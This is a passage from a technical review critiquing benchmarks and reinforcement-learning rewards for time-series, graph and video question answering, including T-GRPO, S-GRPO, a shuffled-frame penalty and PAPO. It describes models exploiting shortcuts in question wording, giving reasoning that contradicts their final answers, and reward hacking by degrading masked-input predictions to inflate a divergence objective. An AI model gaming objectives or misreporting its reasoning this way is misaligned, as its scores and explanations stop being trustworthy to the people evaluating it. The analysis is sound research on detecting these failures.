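A flat series contains no anomaly, so "normal" is a sensible answer to it. But for their main scores, Chen and colleagues compare every answer with the correct answer for the original series, so a system that reads the flat series correctly is marked wrong whenever the original contained an anomaly. A system's score can therefore fall because it read the new values, or hold steady because it ignored them.

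To separate the two, they took the comparison questions whose answers a program can compute exactly, such as which of two series has the larger range, and recomputed the answers after each change. The right answer changed in 327 cases. A model's answer is a correct update if it matches the new right answer, stale if it matches the old one, and otherwise neither.

| System | Correct updates, all changes | Stale, all changes | Correct updates, swap only | Stale, swap only |
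|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | 78.90% | 14.98% | 62.69% | 23.88% |
| ChatTS | 82.87% | 6.12% | 67.16% | 16.42% |
| Time-MQA | 50.76% | 18.04% | 44.78% | 26.87% |
| TimeOmni-VL | 77.98% | 5.50% | 62.69% | 17.91% |

The systems look much better when scored against the recomputed answers. Including cases where the answer stayed the same, ChatTS scored 68.01% against the recomputed answers and 30.49% against the old ones.

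The overall rates probably overstate performance, though. Flat and zero series account for 233 of the 327 cases, and after these changes the right answer is often just that the two series are equal. The swap is a harder test because the system has to compare two ordinary series. Correct updates fall to between 45 and 67% on the swap, based on only 67 cases. If a question has three possible answers (larger, smaller or equal), guessing would give about 33%.

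Time-MQA can also be compared with the same model before its specialised training. In this comparison, which used slightly different settings, training raised correct updates from 17% to 44% and cut stale answers from 43% to 17%. Almost all of the improvement came from flat and zero series. After a swap, correct updates rose only from 28% to 30%.

Some of Time-MQA's higher accuracy came from learning to answer in a valid form. In pattern recognition, training raised its accuracy from 20% to 53% but also raised the share of valid answers from 27% to 91%. On questions that the model answered in a valid form both before and after training, accuracy fell from 74% to 53%.

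The training data may partly explain why models don't reliably change their answers when the series changes. Chen and colleagues searched ChatTS's public training data for pairs of examples in which the question stays the same but the series and the answer change. They checked 50 promising groups and could not confirm any such pairs. Without them, training does little to directly teach a model to follow the series when the question's wording suggests a different answer. Adding such pairs could help, as training on swapped clips did in Ma and Lin's experiment with sound and images.

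Models do far worse when the change is small. *CLIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of irregular clinical measurements, edited only the measurements that determined the answer. Every family of models gave the new correct answer in under 1.2% of cases. Edits that should have made no difference also changed their answers. This test, like changing a single road in the traffic example, is much harder than replacing a whole series. A clinical answer may depend on two or three readings, and a model that relies on an overall impression of the series will miss them.

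### Written reasons and the values they cite

TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, to pick out each claim about the series and check it against the values. The values supported only 49.4% of TimeOmni-1's claims and 50.1% of TimeOmni-VL's. The rest were false or impossible to verify. A human who checked 240 of the claims without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts reached the same verdict on 95.8% of them.

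They also judged each piece of reasoning as a whole, and the table shows how many passed.

| | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| The values support its premises | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Its steps follow from its premises | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Its conclusion matches the final answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

The first row looks worse than the rate for single claims because one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer. If half of all claims are supported and errors are independent, only about 3% of answers with five claims will have no unsupported claims.

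In one example, TimeOmni-1 had to identify which of two series had the larger range. It correctly calculated the ranges as 14 and about 7.29, but concluded that the second was larger and answered accordingly. In another example, it placed the highest value at position 72 when it was at position 100, and its reasoning supported option A, but it answered B.

TimeOmni-1's training included GRPO with rewards for the answer, its format and the forecast error. These are outcome rewards, so unsupported claims are unsurprising, although the audit can't establish that the rewards caused them. The audit also doesn't directly test grounding, because a model could use the series internally but describe it badly, or describe it well but answer from the question's wording.

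### Testing the question and the series separately

Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out shortcuts when they built their benchmark, *QuAnTS*. Each series tracks 24 joints of a simulated person who performs four actions in 16 seconds. The questions are about which actions occurred, how often and in what order. Divo and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on different parts of the input, including a blind version that received only the question. A language model graded the open-ended answers from 0 to 1.

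| Input | Yes or no | Three options | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64.53% | 33.32% | 0.21 |
| Series only | 49.21% | 33.29% | 0.11 |
| Question and series | 62.94% | 34.01% | 0.88 |
| Question and a written list of the actions | 99.10% | 99.98% | 0.94 |
| Humans, with a video | 77.50% | 86.59% | 0.61 |

They describe the question-only scores as close to random guessing and conclude that the questions contain no shortcut. That is correct for the three-option questions but not for the yes-or-no ones, where the blind model's recall, averaged over the two answers, was 64.7%. A model that ignored the question would average about 50%, even if one answer were more common than the other. The wording must therefore contain clues to the answer, and adding the series did not raise this score.

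The same model can learn to read the series when it is trained on open answers. It scored 0.88 on these with both inputs, compared with 0.21 from the question alone. The training signal may explain this. A "yes" is a single token that the question's wording already predicts fairly well, whereas an open answer may have to name or count the actions, so more of the loss depends on the series. Divo and colleagues caution that this training severely damaged the model's general language ability, so its high score is not evidence of a general skill with time series.

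Identifying the actions from the time series is the hard part. When a separate network first identified the four actions and passed their names to the language model Qwen3 8B, the combined system correctly answered 81% of the yes-or-no questions and 88% of the three-option questions.

### Harder benchmarks and newer models

Several benchmarks from 2026 are designed to make guessing harder. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Understanding*, argue that older questions often involve a single series of 50 to 125 values, so a local pattern or a simple statistic is enough to answer them. Their benchmark, TSCognition, uses three to six series of 437 to 1,059 values each. They base the wrong options on local patterns and common misreadings, which should mislead a model that notices only the most striking feature.

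GPT-5.1 scored between 57% and 77% on the benchmark's five tasks without special training. Qiu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the benchmark, scored between 78% and 95%. These scores are hard to interpret because the trained model combines all the series into one weighted average before the language model receives them, which should make it difficult to tell which series a pattern came from. Yet it correctly answered about 90% of the questions about relations between variables. The average may preserve more information than it seems to, or the questions may contain regularities that a model can learn in training. Testing a model trained on the same questions without the series would help decide between these explanations.

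*TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,000 questions by the operations they require: choosing the right time scale, finding the right place in the series and combining separate intervals. The scores below are for questions that need only one operation. They are on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing gives about 0.25.

| Model | Time scale | Place | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
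| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 with analysis tools | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ChatTS | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Time-MQA | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

ChatTS is close to the general models on time scale but near chance on combining intervals, a difference that an overall score would hide. The general models do much better than the specialised ones, so the weaknesses that Chen and colleagues found may not fully apply to the general models.

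Wang and colleagues checked that each answer follows from the series, partly by computing answers with code, but a model may still be able to pick the right option without it. They also left out GPT-5.4 on its own because it had generated the questions, a sensible precaution after Merrill and colleagues' experience with GPT-4. But they included GPT-5.4 with tools, and its scores may have the same problem.

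Simple baselines can expose some of these weaknesses. *ARFBench* (2026), which uses real software incidents, includes a baseline that always picks the most common correct answer in each category. *MMTS-BENCH* (2026) includes tests in which models don't receive the series. Scoring each task separately also helps. In *TSAQA* (2026), one of COMMON-TSQA's sources, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 93% of the true-or-false questions about a series' general characteristics but only 56% of those about anomalies, where guessing would give 50%.

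Evidence about the newest models consists mostly of accuracy scores. On 100 questions that compare two series, Zisling and colleagues report 73% for GPT-5 and 51% for GPT-4o, both reading the values as text. Finding out how much of GPT-5's score comes from the values would require testing it with the series removed, since GPT-4 reached 51% on Merrill and colleagues' two-series questions without any series. *Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering via Decoupled Perception and Reasoning* (2026) also reports accuracy, evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks with tools for analysing the series. A model that computes a range with code uses the values for that step, but it can still choose the wrong series or misread the result.

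A model could pass all of these tests and still fail the traffic question, which also requires a map of how the series are connected. ST-Bench, the benchmark that Ni and colleagues built for STReasoner, supplies both the series and the map.

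## Rewarding better answers with the graph than without it

An outcome reward gives the same score to a correct answer traced through the graph and to a lucky guess. One proposed remedy is to test the model during training with the input removed or corrupted, and give it a bonus if it does better with the input intact. This makes the reward contrastive, meaning that it depends on the difference in performance between the two conditions.

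### Ordered and shuffled video frames

Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R1*, used a reward of this kind for video. They were concerned that a model trained with GRPO would answer from a single frame instead of following events over time. Their method, temporal GRPO (T-GRPO), samples eight answers to a question with the frames in order and four with the frames shuffled. If p is the share of right answers with ordered frames and p̃ the share with shuffled frames, the bonus is

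r = 0.3 if p ≥ p̃, and 0 otherwise

Every right answer in the ordered group gets the bonus on top of its usual reward, and wrong answers get nothing extra. The formula also gives the bonus when the two groups tie, although Feng and colleagues say the ordered group must do better. A model that ignores the order and has an even chance of getting each answer right would therefore earn the bonus on about 58% of questions, and a model that is always right would always earn it. The temporal reward rose during training, but this may partly reflect rising accuracy.

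A 7-billion-parameter model trained with T-GRPO scored higher than a version trained with ordinary GRPO on all six video benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Removing still images from the training data lowered the average score by 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for removing the T-GRPO bonus. Still images can't teach a model to follow the order of events, so these benchmarks probably measure a good deal besides that.

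A larger model classified 75.0% of the T-GRPO version's answers to questions about time as containing temporal reasoning, compared with 60.2% of the GRPO version's. But a model can write about the order of events without relying on it. A more direct test would be to shuffle the frames for both trained models and compare how much accuracy each one loses.

*Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports an independent test of five models tuned with reinforcement learning, including Video-R1. The test added either a false caption to an image or a false opening to the model's reasoning. The results showed that this kind of tuning can make models less robust to misleading text, even when their benchmark scores rise. The test used still images, so it does not measure what T-GRPO's bonus does for video.

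### Why the bonus mostly cancels out

GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question, and T-GRPO gives every right answer in the group the same bonus. If six of eight answers are right, rewards of 1 and 0 give each right answer an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The bonus raises the reward for a right answer to 1.3, which makes both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation 1.3 times as large, so the advantages don't change.

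Whenever the rewards take only two values, the advantages depend only on the share of right answers:

A(right) = √((1 − p) / p)

A(wrong) = −√(p / (1 − p))

Neither formula includes the size of the bonus. The bonus can change the advantages only if the rewards take a third value. This sometimes happens in Video-R1, because correct answers between 320 and 512 tokens long earn another 0.2. The table shows a group of eight answers, with three correct answers within that range and three outside it.

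| Answers | Advantage without the temporal bonus | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|
| Three right, favoured length | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Three right, other length | +0.36 | +0.41 |
| Two wrong | −1.70 | −1.71 |

In this group, the temporal bonus effectively only makes length count slightly less. The reward for a valid format can interact with the bonus in a similar way. If the training code follows the published formula, it is hard to see how the bonus trained the model to follow the order of events. The higher scores may come from these side effects or from chance differences between training runs.

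Without the division by the standard deviation, questions that received the bonus would count for more in training. But the bonus would still reinforce all the right answers to a question equally, including any that the model got from a single frame.

### A simulator for networks

Ni and colleagues apply a similar bonus to graphs in STReasoner. They first needed data that combined series, a graph and text, so they built a simulator based on stochastic differential equations, which describe change over time with a random component. Per unit of time, the value X at node i changes by

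own trend + noise + Σⱼ λᵢ Aⱼᵢ(t) [Xⱼ(t − τⱼᵢ) − Xᵢ(t)]

The sum pulls node i's value towards the value that each upstream node j had τ earlier, where τ is the delay along the edge. A is the strength of the edge, which can vary over the day, and λ is how strongly node i responds to its neighbours. If the flow at Node 4 was 600 vehicles an hour twenty minutes ago, the flow at Node 1 is 300 now, and λA is 0.1 per minute, this term raises the flow at Node 1 by 30 vehicles an hour each minute.

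Only some nodes, such as residential areas, can have their own daily cycle. The rest, such as highway junctions, return to a steady level unless something arrives from upstream. This is a reasonable model of traffic, but it may also create a temporal shortcut, because the shape of a series can help reveal whether its node is a source.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, chose the simulator's settings and checked the results. Ni and colleagues then inspected 1,200 simulated systems by hand and kept 1,064. The systems have 3, 5 or 10 nodes and cover ten subjects, including energy, public health and rivers.

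Some mismatches between text and data may have survived these checks. In the paper's example, a day has 48 half-hourly values. The text describes an evening rush that peaks at step 17 and gives the time as 5 p.m., but step 17 is 8:30 a.m.

### What ST-Bench asks

ST-Bench has four tasks, the first three of them multiple choice.

| Task | What the model has to do | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Etiological reasoning | Choose the scenario that produced the data, such as urban pollution or farm runoff | 207 |
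| Entity identification | Choose the name and description that fit a node | 1,194 |
| Correlation reasoning | Choose the statement that describes how two nodes are related | 1,592 |
| Forecasting | Predict a node's next values from the data and a sentence of context | 280 |

The published examples give the graph as a written list of edges, such as "Node 0 → Node 2; Node 1 → Node 2". The list doesn't include delays, so the model has to work them out from the series. Because the graph that the model might ignore is a line of text rather than a separate modality, success here would not show that the same reward can make a model use graph tokens.

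The published examples differ in how much of the data they require. One correlation question asks how Node 2 and Node 4 are related over a few hours. STReasoner chose the option in which a signal travels from Node 2 to Node 4 through Node 3. The list of edges alone rules out two of the other options, a direct connection and a feedback loop, because the graph has no edge from Node 2 to Node 4 and no path back. The time series are needed only to rule out the last option, that no significant signal passed between the nodes.

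In one entity question, the model has to describe Node 9, the last node in a chain. All four options describe an endpoint, including "Exit Node, Terminal collection station" and "Final Point, Final monitoring point". Nothing in the series or the graph distinguishes the right option from the others. If many questions are like this, part of any improvement on the task must come from learning which wordings tend to be right. Training a model on the same questions without the series or the graph would show how large that part is.

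### Three stages of training

The first stage connects the new series encoder to the language model by training the model on 153,700 simple questions, such as whether an edge runs from one node to another or how long its delay is. Ni and colleagues generated these questions from templates.

The second stage is SFT on worked answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ni and colleagues sampled five answers per question and kept those with the right final answer. Like an outcome reward, this filter accepts lucky guesses.

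The third stage is reinforcement learning on 6,593 questions with spatial-aware GRPO (S-GRPO). For each question, the model writes eight answers with the graph and eight without it, and the method pairs them off in order. An answer with reward r gets a bonus α if it beats a fraction β of its partner's reward:

R = r(with graph) + α if r(with graph) > β × r(without graph)

R = r(with graph) otherwise

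Training then uses R in place of the usual reward to compute the advantages of the answers with the graph.

### Two right answers with different advantages

Suppose there are only four pairs, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, α is 0.2, and β is 1.

| Answer | Reward with the graph | Partner's reward without it | R | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.81 |
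| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | +1 | +1.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.99 |

Answers 1 and 2 are equally correct, but answer 2 gets a larger advantage because its partner was wrong. The model writes the two answers in a pair independently, so the partner reveals nothing about how the model reached answer 2. The model may have traced the roads for answer 1 and guessed answer 2. If the one right answer without the graph had been paired with answer 3 or 4, answers 1 and 2 would both have earned the bonus, and the advantages would have been +1 and −1 again, as in GRPO.

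If answers without the graph are nearly always wrong, the question probably needs the graph. But GRPO only compares answers to the same question, and every right answer is equally likely to be paired with a wrong one. So, averaged over random pairings, S-GRPO gives a right answer traced through the graph no more credit than a guessed one.

### The settings used in training

Ni and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.8. The reward is split equally between the answer and a valid format, so a wrong answer in a valid format scores 0.5. For multiple-choice questions with valid formatting, four pairs of scores are possible.

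| With the graph | Without the graph | Comparison | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 > 0.8 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 1 > 0.4 | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 0.5 > 0.8 is false | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 > 0.4 | Yes |

Because β is below 1, ties earn the bonus. A right answer gets it even if every answer without the graph is also right, so the comparison only affects which wrong answers get the bonus.

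With these settings, all four answers in the earlier example earn the bonus. Subtracting the group's mean removes a uniform bonus, so the advantages are the same as in GRPO and the comparison contributes nothing to the gradient. If the correct answer produced without the graph had been paired with answer 3, the two equally wrong answers would have received advantages of −1.17 and −0.81.

The rule can also create a training signal where GRPO has none, for example when all eight answers with the graph are wrong. If one of their partners is right, the answer paired with it scores 0.5 and the other seven score 0.6. S-GRPO then reinforces the seven with an advantage of +0.38 each and penalises the eighth with −2.65. Chance determines which answer is penalised, so over many questions this adds noise to training and teaches the model nothing about the graph.

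In forecasting, which makes up 8% of the reinforcement learning questions, scores vary continuously and the comparison is very lenient. A forecast with an accuracy score of 0.53 receives the bonus even if the paired forecast made without the graph scored 0.90.

The spatial reward rose steadily during training, and Ni and colleagues interpret this as growing reliance on the graph. However, under these settings the reward would also rise in a model that ignored the graph but became more accurate. If such a model went from 50% to 90% accuracy on every multiple-choice question, the share of answers that earned a bonus would rise from 75% to 91%.

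These conclusions follow from the published rule and settings, and the released code may differ from them.

### Scores with and without the spatial bonus

The next table compares the final model with versions that skip a stage or use ordinary GRPO. The first three columns of figures are accuracies in per cent. Forecast error is better when lower.

| Training | Etiological | Entity | Correlation | Forecast error |
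|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and SFT | 88.41 | 63.32 | 80.97 | 66.65 |
| Alignment, SFT and GRPO | 91.79 | 69.60 | 86.12 | 69.96 |
| Alignment, SFT and S-GRPO | 95.65 | 75.71 | 87.12 | 65.59 |
| SFT and S-GRPO | 91.30 | 67.76 | 83.98 | 69.01 |
| S-GRPO only | 47.34 | 23.20 | 39.20 | 91.92 |

S-GRPO did better than GRPO on every task. The etiological gain is 8 questions out of 207 and the correlation gain is about 16 out of 1,592, both small enough to depend on which questions were in the test. The entity gain, about 73 questions out of 1,194, is much harder to attribute to the choice of questions. But at least some entity questions have options that are indistinguishable in the data, so this gain is weak evidence that the model uses the graph more.

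In forecasting, GRPO raised the error by 3.3 while S-GRPO lowered it by 1.1, so much of the difference between them comes from GRPO making the model worse.

The published rule does not readily explain gains of this size. Ni and colleagues report confidence intervals for S-GRPO over five runs of at most 0.74 points in either direction. Repeating the training of both GRPO and S-GRPO with different random seeds would show whether the difference is reliable.

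S-GRPO also generates twice as many answers, although it learns only from the half written with the graph. The extra compute is modest here, since the whole reinforcement learning stage took 43 of the project's 216 GPU-hours. Still, a fairer baseline would be ordinary GRPO using the same total number of answers, sixteen per question, all written with the graph.

Ni and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus. Values of 0.1 and 0.2 worked well, while 0, 0.5 and 1 each made at least one result worse. They suggest that a large bonus distracts the model from getting the answer right. Chance in how answers are paired could also explain the decline with larger bonuses. With a bonus of 1, a right answer scores 2, while a wrong answer scores 1.5 if its partner is wrong and 0.5 if its partner is right. The partner can therefore change a wrong answer's score by 1, which is twice the 0.5 gap between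 a right answer and a wrong answer whose partner is also wrong.

### Text, pictures and an encoder

Ni and colleagues also trained models that received the series as text or as pictures, and concluded that a separate encoder is necessary. But the final encoder model had an extra advantage because only it went through the alignment stage. The table compares all three after SFT and S-GRPO only.

| Form of the series | Etiological | Entity | Correlation | Forecast error |
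|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 89.37 | 65.41 | 81.34 | 66.35 |
| Pictures | 91.79 | 69.43 | 83.92 | 67.29 |
| Encoder | 91.30 | 67.76 | 83.98 | 69.01 |

Without the alignment stage, the encoder did no better than pictures overall and had the highest forecast error. The encoder's clearest advantage is that it needed fewer input tokens, with 0.08 million for the etiological questions, compared with 0.21 million for pictures and 0.98 million for text.

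The final model also beat GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the three multiple-choice tasks, though neither of those models was trained on ST-Bench. Ni and colleagues report average improvements of 17%, 135% and 40% over the two models, but averaging the scores in their results table gives 17%, 86% and 25%. The two larger models were slightly better at forecasting.

### Does the model rely more on the graph?

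The most direct evidence comes from the etiological task, where Ni and colleagues measured accuracy with and without the graph during reinforcement learning. The gap grew from 0.5 points at step 1 to 5.9 at step 31 and 6.2 at step 51, near the end of training.

The gap could have grown because accuracy with the graph rose or because accuracy without it fell. A fall would mean that the model had got worse at using the rest of the input. In the earlier comparison, accuracy with the graph rose by 7.2 points during this stage, from 88.41% to 95.65%, while the gap grew by only 5.7 points. If the removal test used the same questions, accuracy without the graph also rose slightly, from about 88% to 89%.

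However, the removal test may have used different questions. Gaps of 0.5, 5.9 and 6.2 points correspond to 2, 24 and 25 of the 405 etiological questions in the reinforcement learning data, but no whole number of questions out of 207 gives 5.9. If the test used training questions, the estimate no longer holds, and some of the growth could come from memorising answers to prompts that contained the graph.

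Training could also widen the gap because the model learned only from its answers to prompts with a graph, which made prompts without one relatively unfamiliar. Ordinary GRPO has the same effect. To attribute the wider gap to the spatial bonus, one would have to show that the gap grows more under S-GRPO than under GRPO, but the published test covers only S-GRPO.

At step 1, after SFT, the model did almost as well without the graph as with it, so nearly all of its right answers on this task came from the series and the options. The task therefore gave little incentive to use the graph. Removing the graph from the correlation task, where the edges rule out some options, would be a more informative test.

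Ni and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 judge whether answers explicitly used spatial information. On every task, answers did so more often after training with S-GRPO than with GRPO. As with Video-R1, this measures what the model writes. In the published examples, STReasoner usually begins by restating the edges, which it could do without using them to choose an answer.

### A river test where "yes" is always right

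To test STReasoner on real data, Ni and colleagues used CausalRivers, a dataset of river measurements with a known network. For each edge from A to B, they asked the models whether A has a causal effect on B. They did not train any of the models on these questions.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| STReasoner | 98.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.32% |

As described, the test draws every question from a true edge, so the right answer is always yes, and a model that always answered yes would score 100%. GPT-5.2 scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually did not answer yes, perhaps because it requires stronger evidence before calling a relationship causal. The ranking may therefore reflect how readily each model answers yes.

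If the prompt also listed the edges, as STReasoner's prompts normally do, a model could find the answer in the list without looking at the measurements. The test would then show that STReasoner can look up an edge in a list, which is a very easy form of grounding.

Asking each question in both directions would make the test much more informative. Water flows from A to B, so a model that uses the network should say that A affects B but B does not affect A. Both questions would use the same two measurement series, and a model that always said yes would score 50%.

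### Later rewards

Some later methods for video avoid comparing two separate groups. *FrameGRPO* (2026) notes that when every answer in a group is based on the same selection of frames, poor evidence can make all the rewards equal and leave nothing to learn from. It therefore varies the frames within the group, so that answers based on different evidence are compared directly. An equivalent method for graphs would compute advantages over answers written with different parts of the road map. An answer would then get a higher advantage when its part of the map led to the right result and the others did not, although a lucky guess would get the same advantage.

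Fang, Song and colleagues (2026) also worry that reinforcement learning on video leads to shortcuts. They transform the visual input and reward the model for solving a task about the transformed version. On a road map, the task might be to identify which road the experimenter removed. District names would not help with that, so an ordinary outcome reward would favour answers that use the map. But a model can learn to spot a missing road and still answer the congestion question from the wording.

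Neither method checks whether a particular right answer depended on the input. That requires comparing the same answer under both conditions, as the PAPO method does with the model's probabilities for one answer given an intact image and a masked one.

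## Penalties and objectives that compare intact and corrupted input

T-GRPO and S-GRPO add a bonus when the model does better with the intact input than with a corrupted one. Another design lowers the reward for a correct answer that stays the same after the corruption. A third leaves the reward unchanged and uses the corrupted input to train the model directly to make its predictions depend on the input.

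### A penalty on unchanged answers

Zekun Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tested the first design on Qwen3-VL-8B, a video model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the model answers each question with the frames in order and again with the frames shuffled. The reward for the first answer is

r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

Here a is 1 if the answer is right, f is 1 if its format is valid, and h is 1 if the answer is right and the model gives the same answer for the shuffled video. The strength of the penalty is λ, and setting it to 0 gives an ordinary outcome reward.

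Xu tracked the effect using 640 separate five-option questions about the order of events. Without the penalty, until about step 16 of training, 75 to 78% of answers stayed the same after shuffling. The share then rose between steps 16 and 24 and levelled off at 91%. In a second run with a different random seed, it rose over the same steps and reached 90%. With the penalty, the share levelled off much lower, but accuracy did too.

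| λ | Answers unchanged | Accuracy | Right and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

In Xu's interpretation, the shortcut had inflated accuracy, and the penalty removed the inflated part and left the answers based on the video. The reward itself suggests a less favourable explanation.

### When a wrong answer earns more

These are the rewards for answers in a valid format.

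| Answer with frames in order | Answer with frames shuffled | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Either | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At λ = 1, a wrong answer receives a reward of 0.1 and a right but unchanged answer receives 0. GRPO rescales this small difference into large advantages. If six of eight answers are right and unchanged and two are wrong, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each right one gets −0.58. These are the usual advantages with the signs reversed, so training makes the wrong answers more likely.

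How often this happens depends on the question. If the model answers correctly on the shuffled video with probability q, a right answer on the ordered video receives an average reward of 1 − λq. This reward is below 0.1 when q is above 0.9 for λ = 1, or above 0.45 for λ = 2. Any λ below 0.9 would keep the average reward higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but Xu tested only 1 and 2.

The penalty also shares a weakness with S-GRPO's random pairing. The model generates its answer to the shuffled input separately, so on a given question the penalty is as likely to apply to a correct answer that used the order of events as to one that didn't.

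The published rates are enough to work out what happened to the answers. The figures here are percentages of the test questions.

| Outcome | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, changed by shuffling | 4 | 14 | 17 |
| Right, unchanged | 78 | 47 | 38 |
| Wrong, changed by shuffling | 5 | 19 | 35 |
| Wrong, unchanged | 13 | 20 | 10 |

Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of answers that changed with frame order by 43 points, but 30 of those points were answers that were wrong even with the frames in order. The share of answers that were correct with the frames in order and changed when the order did rose from 4% to 17%.

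### Questions that do not need the order

A model can still answer correctly after the frames are shuffled without relying on a shortcut. If the question is what a boy did after he fell, a single frame of him crying may be enough. Shuffling doesn't change the correct answer, and a model that recognises the crying has used the video, but the penalty treats its answer as a shortcut.

Xu chose questions about the order of events to avoid this problem, but the table suggests that most of them can be answered without knowing that order. The unpenalised model must have answered between 78 and 83% correctly on the shuffled videos. It could have used the individual frames, the wording of the questions or the answer options, and a test without any video would help to distinguish between these.

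The high starting level also limits what can be concluded from the sharp rise. Xu describes 0.75 to 0.78 as low and says the model was still sensitive to the video at that point, but three-quarters of its answers were already unchanged. Training added about 15 points to this existing tendency. Some of the rise could even come from improvement. A model that gets better at questions that don't depend on frame order will give the correct answer both times more often, which raises agreement.

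### Early and late penalties

Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters by resuming the unpenalised run from three different points and training for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the sharp rise, ended at about 0.74 to 0.78 when it began during the rise, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when it began afterwards. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervening.

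The main run with λ = 1 fits this conclusion poorly. It had the penalty from the first step, yet its share of unchanged answers still rose to about 0.89, then fell to 0.67 when training continued for 150 steps. The late penalty may simply need more than 50 steps to work. Each starting point and each nonzero λ had only one run, and as Xu notes, all of them used the same model and form of penalty.

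### Scoring the same answer twice

The second design comes from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. They examined 200 wrong answers from an image model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, samples answers with the intact image as usual. It then feeds the same answers through the model again with most of the image blacked out, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Training maximises

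GRPO objective + γ KL(intact ‖ masked) − η₁ H(intact) − η₂ H(masked)

The KL term increases as the model's predictions depend more on the missing parts of the image. H is entropy, which measures how spread out the predictions are, and γ, η₁ and η₂ are weights.

The KL term is separate from the reward, unlike the bonuses in T-GRPO and S-GRPO, so the comparison within a group can't cancel it. It also compares the probabilities of the same answer with intact and corrupted input, so it can separate answers that depend on the image from those that don't. But it applies to right and wrong answers alike. If the model misreads a diagram in a way that depends on the diagram, the KL term encourages that too, and only the outcome reward discourages it.

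PAPO's results depend on how the image is masked. The method divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blacks out each one with a probability of 0.6. Hiding 60 to 80% of the image worked best. Blacking out all of it worked less well, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning to attend to the image regardless of its content. They masked squares rather than adding noise because noise leaves too much of the content visible. Masking the most prominent squares, as chosen by a separate vision model, also worked less well than masking random ones, perhaps because it hid whole objects.

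### Raising the divergence without seeing better

KL divergence has no upper limit, because it goes to infinity as the probability of an output that is likely with the intact image approaches zero with the masked one. A model can therefore keep raising it by making its predictions with a masked image worse, without reading the image any better.

This kind of exploitation did occur. With γ = 0.02 and no entropy terms, the 7-billion-parameter model began to insert unrelated words and numbers into its reasoning, and its reward collapsed. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in a model trained with GRPO. A smaller model collapsed at γ = 0.04, averaging 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO.

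Entropy rose during the collapse, so Wang and colleagues added the two entropy terms to keep entropy low. The terms prevented the collapse at γ = 0.02 but not at 0.04. Penalising only the entropy of the intact predictions also prevented the collapse, while penalising only the entropy of the masked predictions delayed it.

Other papers change the divergence term. *Perception Without Engagement* (2026), which uses a similar objective for video, blocks the gradient through the corrupted branch so that an update can't directly worsen the model's predictions on corrupted input. Those predictions can still get worse indirectly because the branches share weights. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) uses a bounded substitute for KL divergence to push a model away from memorised reasoning, because maximising KL divergence directly encourages reward hacking.

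### The printed estimator measures something else

Let p be the probability of a token with the intact image and q its probability with the masked one. The divergence that PAPO names, KL(intact ‖ masked), is the average of log(p/q) over tokens sampled with the intact image. PAPO estimates it with the expression

ratio − log(ratio) − 1

which is never negative. Wang and colleagues cite Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a post on estimating KL divergences from samples. The documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function that uses the same expression, specifies which way up the ratio goes. The probability under the sampling distribution belongs in the denominator, so the ratio here should be q/p. The PAPO paper prints p/q.

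With q/p, the expression averages to the KL divergence. With p/q, it averages to a different quantity, the chi-squared divergence minus the KL divergence:

Σ p²/q − 1 − KL(intact ‖ masked)

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the intact input. The table shows what happens as the masked input makes the first answer less likely.

| Masked probability of the first answer | KL divergence | Average of the printed expression |
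|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 4.08 |
| 0.01 | 3.19 | 59.85 |

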